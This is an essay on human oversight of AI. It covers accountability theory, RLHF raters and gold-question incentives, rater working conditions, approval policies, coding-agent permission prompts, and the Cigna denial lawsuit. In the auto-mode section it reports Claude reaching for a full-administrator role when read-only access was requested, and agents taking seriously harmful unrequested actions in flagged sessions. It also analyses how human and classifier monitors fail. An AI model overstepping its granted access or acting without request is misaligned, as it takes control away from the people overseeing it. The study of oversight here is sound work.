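# Accountability of human overseers of AI, and its limits as a safety mechanism

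## Who oversees AI systems, and how accountability is supposed to work

Human oversight of AI means giving people the job of judging, correcting or stopping an AI system. Developers use it during training, when people grade a model's answers. The businesses and hospitals that run AI systems use it afterwards, when people check what those systems do. Some laws require it, such as Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people monitoring a system and intervening in it to make harm less likely and less severe.

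People who oversee machines get tired, hurry, and sometimes do not care very much. Accountability is the traditional remedy. If overseers have to explain their decisions to somebody who can punish them, they should take more care, and the AI system should then do less harm. It is fairly plausible that accountability makes overseers more careful, but whether their care reduces harm depends on several other conditions, most of which have little to do with how conscientious they are.

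### Raters, reviewers and supervisors

An overseer is anyone whose job is to judge, correct or stop an AI system. Overseers have very different amounts of power over the systems they oversee.

A rater scores or compares AI outputs so that a developer can train a model on the judgements. In a typical task, a contractor who never meets the patients reads a question about a skin rash and marks the better of two model answers.

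A reviewer checks what a system does in actual use and can approve or reject it. In Utah, for example, the start-up Nolla Health is running a pilot in which an AI system prescribes creams and other topical treatments for acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a licensed physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews the prescriptions daily, after they have been issued. In the third, a physician reviews a weekly sample.

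A supervisor sets the rules for raters and reviewers and can overrule them. Doctronic, another company with a Utah pilot, uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, and its own physicians review the results. In the first five months, the system declined to recommend renewal in 28% of cases, and the physicians judged 31% of those refusals too cautious. Adam Oskowitz, the company's co-chief executive, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the company can "tune the system" to approve more after such verdicts. A physician's opinion about one patient can therefore change how the system handles every later patient, but only if a supervisor decides to make the change. Supervisors also answer to people above them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy may require changes to the pilot if it observes risks, according to its *Doctronic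 AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page.

### How a rating reaches the model

Raters affect an AI system indirectly, through a process most developers call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the first step, the model writes two answers to the same prompt, a rater picks one, and the developer collects a great many such choices.

The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. It gives each answer a score, *r*, and the usual formula turns a pair of scores into a probability:

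P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A and B have equal scores, there is a 50% chance that the rater prefers A. That chance rises to about 73% if A scores one point higher, and about 88% if A scores two points higher. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices.

Finally, the AI model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. No human reads most of the answers in this stage, and no rater reads most of the answers the finished model gives to the public. A rater's care affects those answers only through the reward model, which combines that rater's choices with everyone else's.

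### What makes someone accountable

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on the European Union's institutions, Mark Bovens treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", his word for whoever judges the actor. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

The accountability of an AI overseer can be split into five parts: a duty to explain, a record of what happened, someone who judges, a standard to judge by, and a consequence. Bovens does not list the record and the standard separately, but both are necessary. *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes a formula by Olsen that puts establishing the facts and applying standards alongside the capacity to sanction. The physician who approves acne prescriptions, for example, has a duty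 to explain that comes from her licence and her contract. The record is a log of what the system proposed and what she did with it. Her employer, a licensing board or a court can judge her against what a competent physician would have prescribed, and the consequence could be anything from an awkward meeting to the loss of her licence. If the log shows only that she clicked "approve", nobody can tell afterwards whether she read the case.

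Bovens considers an actor accountable only if it could face a sanction, which can be as informal as bad publicity. Without that possibility, the actor is only supplying information. By this test, a company that publishes its review logs is transparent but not yet accountable. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement by which someone can call an actor to account, from accountability as a virtue, the looser sense people have in mind when they praise an organisation as "accountable". Only the mechanism specifies who can do what to a careless reviewer.

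Liability is the part of accountability that the law enforces, through damages, fines, professional discipline or criminal penalties. People can also be held accountable without being liable, as when a rater loses a contract over sloppy work.

Responsibility is harder to define because it can concern either future conduct or past events. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes the forward-looking kind as an obligation that comes with a role, such as a driver's obligation to guard against collisions. The backward-looking kind concerns who answers for what has already happened. According to *Don't blame me* (2026), it typically requires that the person's actions led to the outcome and that the person understood enough of the situation. In that study's experiment, which involved a drone crash, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less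 knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one.

Institutions can call people to account without meeting either condition. A reviewer can then become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system the reviewer had little power to control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a loan-servicing system that froze customers' accounts after a human reviewer, who handled three hundred proposals a day, approved the freezes. In an eight-hour day with no breaks, that workload leaves 96 seconds for each proposal. According to the book, the company remains accountable even though the reviewer approved the freezes.

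### Oversight and control

Control also differs from accountability, and this distinction matters most for safety. Bovens points out that orders, laws and financial incentives all control conduct without requiring anyone to explain anything. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) draw a related distinction between control and oversight of AI systems. In their usage, control happens before or during operation and aims to prevent a failure. Oversight happens afterwards or at the level of policy and management, and often works by detecting failures, repairing them, or giving people a reason to prevent the next one.

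Under this scheme, the Utah physician exercises control when she approves each prescription in advance. When she reads a weekly sample months later, she is doing oversight. RLHF counts as control because it shapes the model before release, while liability for harm counts as oversight.

Manheim and Homewood add that oversight meant to prevent harm always requires some form of control. This seems right, and it limits what accountability can achieve. A fine acts on the overseer, so it can affect the AI system only if the overseer can block an output, change a setting or switch the system off.

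### Why people expect accountability to work

It is reasonable to expect accountability to influence conduct in advance, even though review comes after the event. Bovens explains that people who know they will be judged anticipate the verdict and adjust their behaviour beforehand. Manheim and Homewood make a similar point about organisations. The prospect of review after a failure can push managers to reduce risk in advance, and the review itself can keep the failure from recurring and warn other firms.

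Experience in other professions also suggests that personal accountability has some effect. When a patient complains of a medical error, a disciplinary tribunal tries to establish how far the individual physician met professional standards. Auditors sign their names to company accounts and can lose the right to practise. Authorities can withdraw pilots' licences, and investigators reconstruct accidents from flight recorders. Commercial flying became very safe under this system, but it is hard to say how much the threat of sanctions contributed, since training and equipment improved over the same decades and aviation authorities often promise leniency to crew who report their own mistakes.

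The other argument is that accountability helps victims. A patient who has received the wrong drug gains much more from a named person who has to explain what happened than from questioning a model. Baum and colleagues defend a version in which the person who sets an AI agent to work owes an answer even when not at fault, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions. The argument holds even if overseers catch no faults, but it supports accountability as redress, not as a safety mechanism.

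### The chain from a person to a stopped fault

As a safety mechanism, accountability depends on a chain of events. Suppose an AI system makes a fault, such as prescribing a cream to someone who is allergic to it. A human overseer stops the fault only if the case reaches a person, the person checks it, the check reveals the fault, and the person has the power and the will to act. The chance of all this is a product:

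P(stopped) = P(reaches) × P(checks, if it reaches) × P(reveals, if checked) × P(acts, if revealed)

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, so they can be multiplied even when the steps influence one another. Manheim and Homewood suggest a shorter version, coverage × detection × remediation, as a simple metric for firms that have no other. Splitting detection into checking and revealing is useful because a penalty can make someone check but has much less effect on whether checking reveals the problem.

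The later steps correspond to conditions that other researchers reached by a different approach. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) argues that an overseer is effective only with causal power over the system, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar, includes a summary of that work, which states that an overseer is effective exactly when they are morally responsible and have fitting intentions. If so, a reviewer who lacks the knowledge or power to stop a fault is both an ineffective safeguard and a poor candidate for blame.

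As a hypothetical example, suppose half of all faults reach a human reviewer, who checks 60% of those cases, spots the fault in 70% of the cases checked, and acts on 90% of the faults spotted. Out of 100 faults, 50 would reach the reviewer, who would check 30, spot 21 and stop about 19 (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.19).

| Illustrative case | Reaches | Checks | Reveals | Acts | Faults stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
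| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 19% |
| Reviewer checks every time | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 32% |
| Reviewer checks every time and always acts | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 35% |
| Every case reaches the reviewer, whose habits stay the same | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 38% |

A penalty for the reviewer mainly makes her check more cases. If she never skipped a case again, the share of faults stopped would rise from 19% to about 32%. No larger penalty could raise it further through the checking link, because the other three links limit it. The penalty might also make her more willing to act, which would add about another three percentage points, but it cannot give her authority she lacks. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist can correct one AI-written report, but only a clinical lead can suspend the tool.

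Even 32% may be too high, because a reviewer who must now check every case in the same hours has less time for each one. If the chance that a check reveals the fault fell from 0.7 to 0.42, the whole gain would disappear. Agreement rates also don't show how well reviewers are checking. Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations to renew, which could mean that the system was good and the doctors were careful, or that the doctors tended to go along with the machine (automation bias).

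The chain is different in the professions that give accountability its good reputation. A surgeon does not depend on a sample to bring her a case, and she does the work herself. She largely controls the steps that an AI reviewer cannot influence, so pressure on her to be diligent affects the result more or less directly. A rater's diligence affects the result even less directly than a reviewer's, because the bad kind of answer has to appear among the comparisons, and the rater can act on it only by shifting a reward model that thousands of other choices also shape.

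Penalties on supervisors could in principle do more, because supervisors decide how many cases reach a person. But they have a commercial incentive to send fewer, since automation is meant to save the expense of human review. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will sample 10% of cases in the second phase of its pilot. If the other illustrative numbers stay the same, a reviewer who checked every sampled case would catch about 6% of all faults.

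Sampling works better against a recurring fault. With 10% sampling and the original checking rate of 60%, the chance of catching any single occurrence is just under 4%, but the chance of catching at least one in 50 independent occurrences is about 85%. A supervisor can then correct the system for later patients. On average, roughly 25 patients would encounter the fault before the one whose case exposed it. The calculation also assumes that reviewers can recognise the fault. If they cannot, all 50 cases go through, however carefully anyone checks.

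## How the people who rate AI answers are checked, paid and dismissed

A developer that trains its model on human ratings often does not employ the raters. Google buys ratings from GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese firm Hitachi. GlobalLogic employs some of its raters directly and gets others through at least seven staffing firms, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by a union of Alphabet workers (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity. The report is based on a 2025 survey of 160 American data workers and interviews with 15 of them. The two groups found respondents through social media and worker networks, so the sample may well include too many people with complaints, but the report gives an unusually detailed picture of how companies control this kind of work. The respondents worked for 28 vendors at a median wage of $15 an hour, and had been with their current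 employer for a median of one year. Google does not publish how many people do this work for it. An estimate in The Nation (2025) was as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors.

Raters often know little about the purpose of their work. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), an article in Chinese, describes "Katya", a former journalist who took a job with Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers. She joined several hundred people who were writing sample questions, ideal answers and checklists of what made an answer ideal. Managers called the developer only "the client", and nobody told her what the project was for. A rater quoted in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* had "no idea where it was going, how it was being used". *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), which draws on leaked documents, shows that contractors on OpenAI's Project Lily know rather more, because they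 read real ChatGPT conversations. Not knowing the purpose of the work affects the quality of the ratings as well as morale. A small error about drug doses matters much more in a medical product than in a tool for writing fiction, and a rater who doesn't know which one she is training can't weigh it properly.

### Entry tests, guidelines and time limits

Vendors commonly test applicants before giving them work. One applicant, Katya, was interviewed by an AI system called Melvin, then had to pass a background check and install monitoring software. In a survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 53% of respondents said they weren't paid for the time they spent on qualification tests, and one described passing such tests and then getting no tasks. An entry test can screen out people who can't do the work, but it is much weaker evidence of how carefully they will read answers after rating hundreds of pairs.

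Written guidelines define what counts as a good answer. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas said raters had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that did not cover the range of answers they saw each day. A fact checker in Florida described three or four revisions of the instructions in quick succession. Only 14% of respondents thought their employer had made the requirements for staying in good standing completely clear. Most of the others were at least partly without a standard to be judged by, which is a basic part of accountability.

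Time limits can also reduce accuracy. Among the 69% of respondents whose jobs set an average estimated time for each task, more than half said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. A Telus worker described being allowed five minutes for a three-hour video, and said that if he spent ten minutes on it, the company would pay him for only five. A rater in that position earns less per hour by being careful, even if the guidelines require care.

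### How much a gold question can catch

To check whether raters follow the guidelines, companies mix gold questions into their work, which look like ordinary tasks but have answers the company already knows. Telus scores its raters every week on quality-control tasks, according to one of its workers.

Suppose a rater answers 20 gold questions and needs 17 correct to pass. If she answers each one correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, her chance of passing is

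P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) p^k (1 − p)^(20 − k), summed over k = 17, 18, 19, 20

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* answers are correct. A rater who is right 95% of the time passes about 98% of the time. One who is right 80% of the time passes about 41% of the time, and someone guessing between two answers passes about 0.1% of the time. So the test is excellent at catching guessers and fairly poor at catching people who are only somewhat careless.

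Repeating the test helps separate the two raters, because the 80% rater has only about a 3% chance of passing four weekly tests in a row, compared with 94% for the 95% rater. But good raters can also fail through bad luck, and over a year of weekly tests the 95% rater is more likely than not to fail at least once. A company that dismissed people after a single failure would therefore lose most of its careful raters.

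### Paying a bonus for passing

A company can tie raters' pay to their results on the test. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analyse this arrangement with a principal-agent model, the standard tool in economics for cases where one party pays another for effort it can't observe. The company, as principal, first offers a contract, and the rater, as agent, then decides how hard to work.

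In one version of the model, the rater reads a share θ of the items carefully and flips a coin on the rest. On questions that any careful reader would get right, her accuracy is therefore θ + (1 − θ)/2, or (1 + θ)/2. An accuracy of 95% corresponds to reading 90% of the items carefully, and an accuracy of 80% to reading only 60%.

The company can't see the rater's level of care, θ, so it estimates θ from *n* gold questions. It pays everyone a base wage W₀ and adds a bonus W_b if the estimate passes the test. The rater's payoff is G(w) − E(θ), where G(w) is how much she values her pay *w* and E(θ) is the burden of her effort. The company's payoff is μ(θ) − w, the value of the data minus the pay. Liu and colleagues assume that the rater dislikes risk and that each further improvement in care takes at least as much effort as the last. She accepts the job only if it is at least as good as her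 alternatives, and then chooses the θ that suits her best.

In the 20-question example, raising her accuracy from 80% to 95% would raise her chance of the bonus by about 57 percentage points. With a $10 bonus, that is worth $5.73 on average. If she is indifferent to risk, she will make the extra effort as long as she would do it for less than $5.73.

The company may not be able to solve the problem by adding more questions, because the rater can respond to a more accurate test by putting in less effort, as the table shows for two tests with the same 85% pass mark. If her effort were fixed, the chance of a wrong verdict would shrink exponentially as the number of questions, *n*, grew.

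| Rater's accuracy | Chance of 17 or more out of 20 | Chance of 170 or more out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 87% | 99% |
| 80% | 41% | 4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | almost 0% |

Slipping from 95% to 90% accuracy lowers the rater's chance of getting the bonus by about 12 percentage points on the short test, but by only about one on the long test. The long test is far better at catching the rater who is 80% accurate, but it does little to discourage modest slacking. The company can respond by raising the pass mark, and the rater will then aim a little above the new one. Luck still affects whether she gets the bonus, and because she dislikes risk, the company has to pay her extra to accept it.

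This explains the paper's main result. Liu and colleagues prove that, under the best contract that still produces the effort the company wants, the variance of the test's outcome shrinks at the rate Θ(1/√(n log n)), where *n* is the number of gold questions and Θ means "apart from constant factors". The company's loss compared with being able to see effort directly shrinks at least that fast. The rate is slow. Going from 20 gold questions to 80 would cut 1/√(n log n) by about 59%, and cutting it to a tenth of its value at 20 would take roughly 880. These figures are illustrations, since the theorem describes large *n*.

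*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, compares pass-or-fail bonuses with linear contracts, under which pay rises steadily with the score, and finds that linear contracts do better. The company's loss under a linear contract shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of questions, so ten times as many questions reduce it to a tenth. No other type of contract can improve on that rate. A rater on a linear contract always loses a little money by making less effort, whereas one on a pass-or-fail bonus loses almost nothing until she gets near the pass mark.

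### What makes a good gold question

Liu, Cai and colleagues derive two criteria for gold questions from their model. A gold question should have a highly certain answer, because otherwise the company can't distinguish a careless rater from one with a different opinion. It should also have the same format as the ordinary items, so that raters can't spot it and save their effort for it. They recommend using a few tens to about a hundred gold questions, and warn that raters can manipulate a set that is too small.

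To find such questions cheaply, they use an existing reward model and choose the comparisons where its confidence is highest. In most of the six preference datasets they tested, one reward model matched the recorded choice more than 90% of the time on the 10% of comparisons where its confidence was highest.

They then recruited 90 people on Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person chose the safer answer in nine comparisons, two of which were gold questions, and received a bonus worth half the base payment for getting both right. For 45 participants, the gold questions included an instruction to pick a particular answer, such as "please select Response 2". The other 45 saw the same questions without the instruction and had to judge the answers. Among people with the ordinary-looking questions, those who passed were right on 92.2% of the remaining items and those who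 failed were right on 81.1%. With the instructed questions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The ordinary-looking questions separated good raters from bad ones somewhat better, with a gap of 11 percentage points instead of 7. The experiment was small, and because both groups were offered the same bonus, it doesn't show whether a bonus makes raters more careful.

The seven remaining items also had fairly clear answers, unlike much of what raters judge. In an example Liu and colleagues give from a public dataset, someone asks about the history of the bed and two models write similar, competent essays. There is no right choice, so a company can't use the comparison as a gold question.

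Many judgements that matter for safety have the same problem. Contractors on Project Lily have to judge whether ChatGPT's answers are too sycophantic, and careful people will disagree about where encouragement turns into flattery. The company could write gold questions with grossly flattering answers, but these would test raters only on easy cases. Choosing gold questions with a reward model makes this worse, because it selects cases where the developer already has a confident prediction and needs human judgement least.

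Other judgements have a right answer that the rater doesn't know. Google's contractors used to encourage raters to pass specialised content to someone with more expertise, but according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google changed the policy in late 2024 to encourage raters to rate the parts they understood. A rater could follow that policy carefully and still prefer an answer whose one dangerous sentence was in a part she didn't understand. Gold questions written by specialists would reveal that she lacked the necessary knowledge, but a bonus couldn't give her that knowledge during the task.

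### Agreement scores and expert audits

Without a known answer, a company can compare the rater with somebody else. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate how much such a comparison reveals. Suppose that on some question a careful rater would choose answer A with probability *p* and the expert auditing her would choose it with probability *q*. If she treats a share θ of items carefully, the two agree with probability

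P(agree) = (1 + cθ)/2, where c = 4(p − ½)(q − ½)

If a careful rater and the expert checking her work are each 95% likely to choose answer A, they agree about 90% of the time. A rater who flips a coin agrees with the expert half the time, so a short audit will usually tell the two raters apart. If the careful rater and the expert are each only 60% likely to choose A, they agree 52% of the time, and a hundred audited answers would be almost useless for distinguishing her from the coin-flipper.

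Real preference data contains many close calls. On three of the four datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, even an ideal auditor would need to inspect between 100 and 500 answers per rater to keep errors reasonably low. The fourth had clearer preferences and needed far fewer. If a rater produces 1,000 answers a week, a weekly audit could mean redoing up to half of the work. Liu and colleagues point out that a company that could afford this could hire experts to do the rating instead, but would then have to work out how to assess them.

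Raters can also get low agreement scores for being right. Imagine a set of medical questions, each with two possible answers. A well-informed rater picks the correct answer 90% of the time, while the person checking her is misled by a plausible mistake and picks the correct answer only 30% of the time. They agree on 34% of the questions (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7). Someone flipping a coin would score higher, agreeing with the checker on 50%. If the informed rater cares about her score, she will start choosing what she expects the checker to choose, and the training data will lose the knowledge she was hired for. A former worker for Outlier, a rating platform, described a similar experience to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. The worker specialized in business, but a non-specialist marked down their answer. Managers preferred that the worker raise their average by doing more tasks instead of appealing.

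Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest that the company show each rater some items twice and count how often the two choices match. This check needs no expert and doesn't penalise unusual opinions. In their calculations it beat expert auditing over a wide range of sample sizes, especially where opinions were closely divided. But their model assumes that careless raters choose at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer will match her own choices perfectly, and so will one who misunderstands the guidelines in the same way every time.

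The company also cannot easily judge one rater's effort by how the finished model turns out, because that depends on everyone's ratings and often on AI-generated data too.

### Raters who hand their work to an AI

Senior raters also look for raters who use AI to do the job. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, found several contractors on OpenAI projects who had lost their work for this reason. One contractor said people used AI "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Those are one person's impressions from September 2026, and dismissals include only the people who were caught, so neither gives a reliable estimate of how common the practice is. Projects for OpenAI can involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document that Cox obtained, so even a small percentage would be a lot of people.

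Senior raters may not use detection software to identify AI use, on the grounds that it is unreliable, and may not use AI themselves, even for translation or grammar. They must instead judge the overall pattern of a rater's work, including repeated words, characteristic punctuation and suspiciously fast completion. They also may not tell a rater why they suspect AI, since that would help cheats hide it, but this secrecy would make it hard for an honest rater who works fast and often uses em dashes to defend herself. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

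Gold questions are not much help in detecting raters who use AI, because they need clear answers and AI models handle clear cases best. A model that is right on 95% of them will pass the 20-question test 98% of the time, probably more often than a tired person would. Repeated items are also unlikely to reveal AI use if the model gives the same answer both times. A bigger bonus for passing could therefore increase the use of AI, since it rewards a high score however the rater gets it.

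When a rater secretly uses a chatbot, the developer pays for a human opinion but gets another model's preferences, which may have the same blind spots as the model being trained. Companies also train models on AI-generated ratings deliberately, but then they can choose the model that produces the ratings and allow for its weaknesses.

Sabotage is a smaller concern, but it is harder to excuse as a shortcut. A contractor who had worked for various AI companies told Cox that they either chose answers at random or purposely picked the worst one. Random choices weaken the signal from careful raters, and deliberately wrong ones cancel out some of it. Someone who always chose the worst answer would quickly fail gold questions unless they could recognise them. The contractor doubted that their ratings made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too.

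### Suspension and mass dismissal

The final sanction is the loss of pay or work. Vendors often use automated systems to flag raters who miss their targets. In a survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. One former Outlier worker got a notice about breaking community guidelines, wrote to the support address and received what looked like a template reply. Three months later, a manager who knew the worker got the account restored. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, said the platform withholds its reasons for suspensions to avoid helping scammers. Much of this falls short of accountability by Bovens's definition, because raters face judgement and consequences but get little or no chance to explain themselves. This treatment also makes it hard for raters to learn what they did wrong.

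Public evidence suggests that the largest dismissals of 2025 had little to do with individual mistakes. In August, more than 200 contractors working on Google's AI products lost their jobs, most of them at GlobalLogic, Goreja wrote in Business Standard, citing an investigation by WIRED. The cuts came in at least two rounds with little or no warning. Andrew Lauzon, who had worked on Gemini since March 2024, received an email on 15 August ending his contract and, when he asked why, was told it was a "ramp-down", according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Lays Off Over 200 Contractors Working On Gemini And AI Overviews*. GlobalLogic workers had published a letter in April demanding better pay parity and job security, and the dismissals raised concerns about retaliation against union organising. The timing makes those concerns reasonable but doesn't establish the motive.

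In September, Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed about 500 of the 1,500 people on the team that trained its chatbot, Grok. Staff took a series of tests on the Thursday and the dismissals followed on the Friday night, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*, which relays reporting by Business Insider. The tests were supposed to determine people's future roles, according to The Decoder's *xAI cuts 500 jobs*. But the company's email, quoted in Gulf News' *Elon Musk’s xAI cuts 500 jobs in Grok shake-up*, attributed the cuts to a change of strategy and said xAI would "no longer need most generalist AI tutor positions". The workers lost access to company systems at once and were paid until their contracts ended or until 30 November at the latest. By March 2026, xAI was advertising for bankers, traders and credit analysts to do similar work, according to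 Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026). Hiring specialists makes sense if raters lack the knowledge to judge an answer, but the company must then find someone who can check the specialists.

Dismissals of this kind weaken the incentive to be careful. How strongly the threat of dismissal motivates a rater depends on how much being careful lowers the chance of dismissal and how much the job is worth. At the survey's medians of $15 an hour and 29 hours a week, a rater earns $435 a week. If she otherwise expects 40 more weeks of work, and being careful lowers her chance of dismissal by ten percentage points, it raises her expected earnings by about $1,740, ignoring what she could earn elsewhere. If the project is likely to end in four weeks regardless, it raises them by about $174.

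A vendor could restore some of the incentive by giving the next project to people with good records. Mercor did offer Katya another job a few days after cancelling her first project, which had paused two days after she joined. But the incentive works only if raters believe their records count. One worker with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that people who had been promised raises were among the first dismissed, and that good and bad workers alike were "randomly let go".

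## Company rules on who must approve, escalate and answer for AI decisions

Raters can only give opinions of an AI system, but companies give reviewers and supervisors the power to stop it from acting, and write policies on how to use that power. A thorough policy covers who must approve an action, what they must look at first, how quickly they must answer, whom to ask when unsure, who can overrule them, and what to log.

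A company's policy on who must approve, escalate and answer for AI decisions binds employees, who can lose their jobs for ignoring it. It has no effect on the AI system unless somebody also builds it into the system's training, permissions or release procedure. For example, a rule that an employee must approve changes to the customer database will not by itself stop a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, if the agent has permission to make those changes.

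| | Written rule | The same rule built into the system |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The database engineer on duty approves every deletion | Only the engineer's login can delete records |
| What they look at | The command and the records it would affect | The approve button stays locked until the engineer opens the list of records |
| How fast | Within an hour | An unanswered request expires and nothing happens |
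| Where doubts go | To the head of data | A "refer" button sends the request on and keeps the agent waiting |
| Who can overrule | The chief technology officer | The system accepts an override only from that officer's login |
| What the log holds | The decision and the reason for it | The command won't run until someone enters a reason |

Written rules alone may not stop an AI agent from deleting half of a company's customer records overnight, and afterwards they mainly help the company work out who is to blame.

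The built-in rules in the table all work through permissions. Training is a looser control, since rewarding a model for asking before it deletes anything makes unapproved deletions rarer but doesn't rule them out. A stop on release applies earlier than either, keeping a new model or update from the public until someone approves it. The approver has to decide before anyone has seen how the system behaves with millions of users.

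A company policy can ensure that AI decisions reach someone with the power to act on them, but it is much harder to write a rule that makes that person check them.

### Permission prompts in coding agents

Coding agents provide unusually good data on whether people check what they approve, because the software records every answer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally needed users' permission before it ran commands or changed files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and the company's engineers called the resulting inattention "approval fatigue". *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%.

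A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 99% of commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of them. The difference in rejection rates between plans and commands is more informative. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude submitted for approval, compared with 3% of the individual commands. Some of that difference must come from taste, since people reject plans they merely dislike, but it suggests that they read plans more closely than commands.

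Anthropic also tested directly whether people check the commands they approve. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work with the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

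Auto mode, an automated check in which a classifier examines each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89.0%. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

People probably take more care with their own code than with a test project where a bad command can't hurt them. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want this result, because it was about to make auto mode the default. Still, the gap is very large, and one would expect the decline over a session if clicking "approve" had become a habit.

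As of June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking for approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips approval prompts altogether. A user's employer might well have required a human to approve every command, and nobody could have seen from the log alone, without checking the settings, that this wasn't happening.

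Since August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user chose otherwise. An Anthropic employee once asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account, and a classifier blocked it. The software goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session.

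Evidence from ordinary use also favours auto mode, though less conclusively. Anthropic looked at sessions its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model did the grading, and users chose their own mode, so other differences between the two groups could explain part of the gap.

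In auto mode, a classifier reviews commands in place of a person, but it can't be held accountable for its decisions. This is probably still better for routine work, since the people in the experiment caught only about one dangerous command in seven. Someone has to answer for the commands the classifier misses, and the obvious candidates are the supervisors who chose it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working infrastructure themselves.

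### Cigna's medical directors

Following an approval rule also requires enough time to review every case properly. A company that provides much less has in effect cancelled its own rule. The plaintiffs' figures in a lawsuit against the American health insurer Cigna imply a very large shortfall of this kind.

The plaintiffs say Cigna's policies promised that a medical director, a doctor working for the insurer, would decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. Cigna used a process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to pick out claims whose diagnosis codes didn't meet its criteria for the procedure. A medical director then signed the denials. The person signing faces much the same problem with PxDx as with a modern AI model, though PxDx seems far simpler, and Cigna (2025) denied in its answer to the complaint that it was an "algorithm" at all.

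The case, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, began in July 2023. The plaintiffs allege that Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. According to the complaint, as summarised in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The plaintiffs also allege that a single medical director rejected 60,000 claims in one month, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023).

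At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. If each needed two minutes, they would take 10,000 hours, or about 31 doctors doing nothing else for two months. One doctor could not do that much work in two months, even under threat of discipline.

Cigna disputes this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions, the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. Cigna said they could work efficiently because the coverage policy had already settled the medical question.

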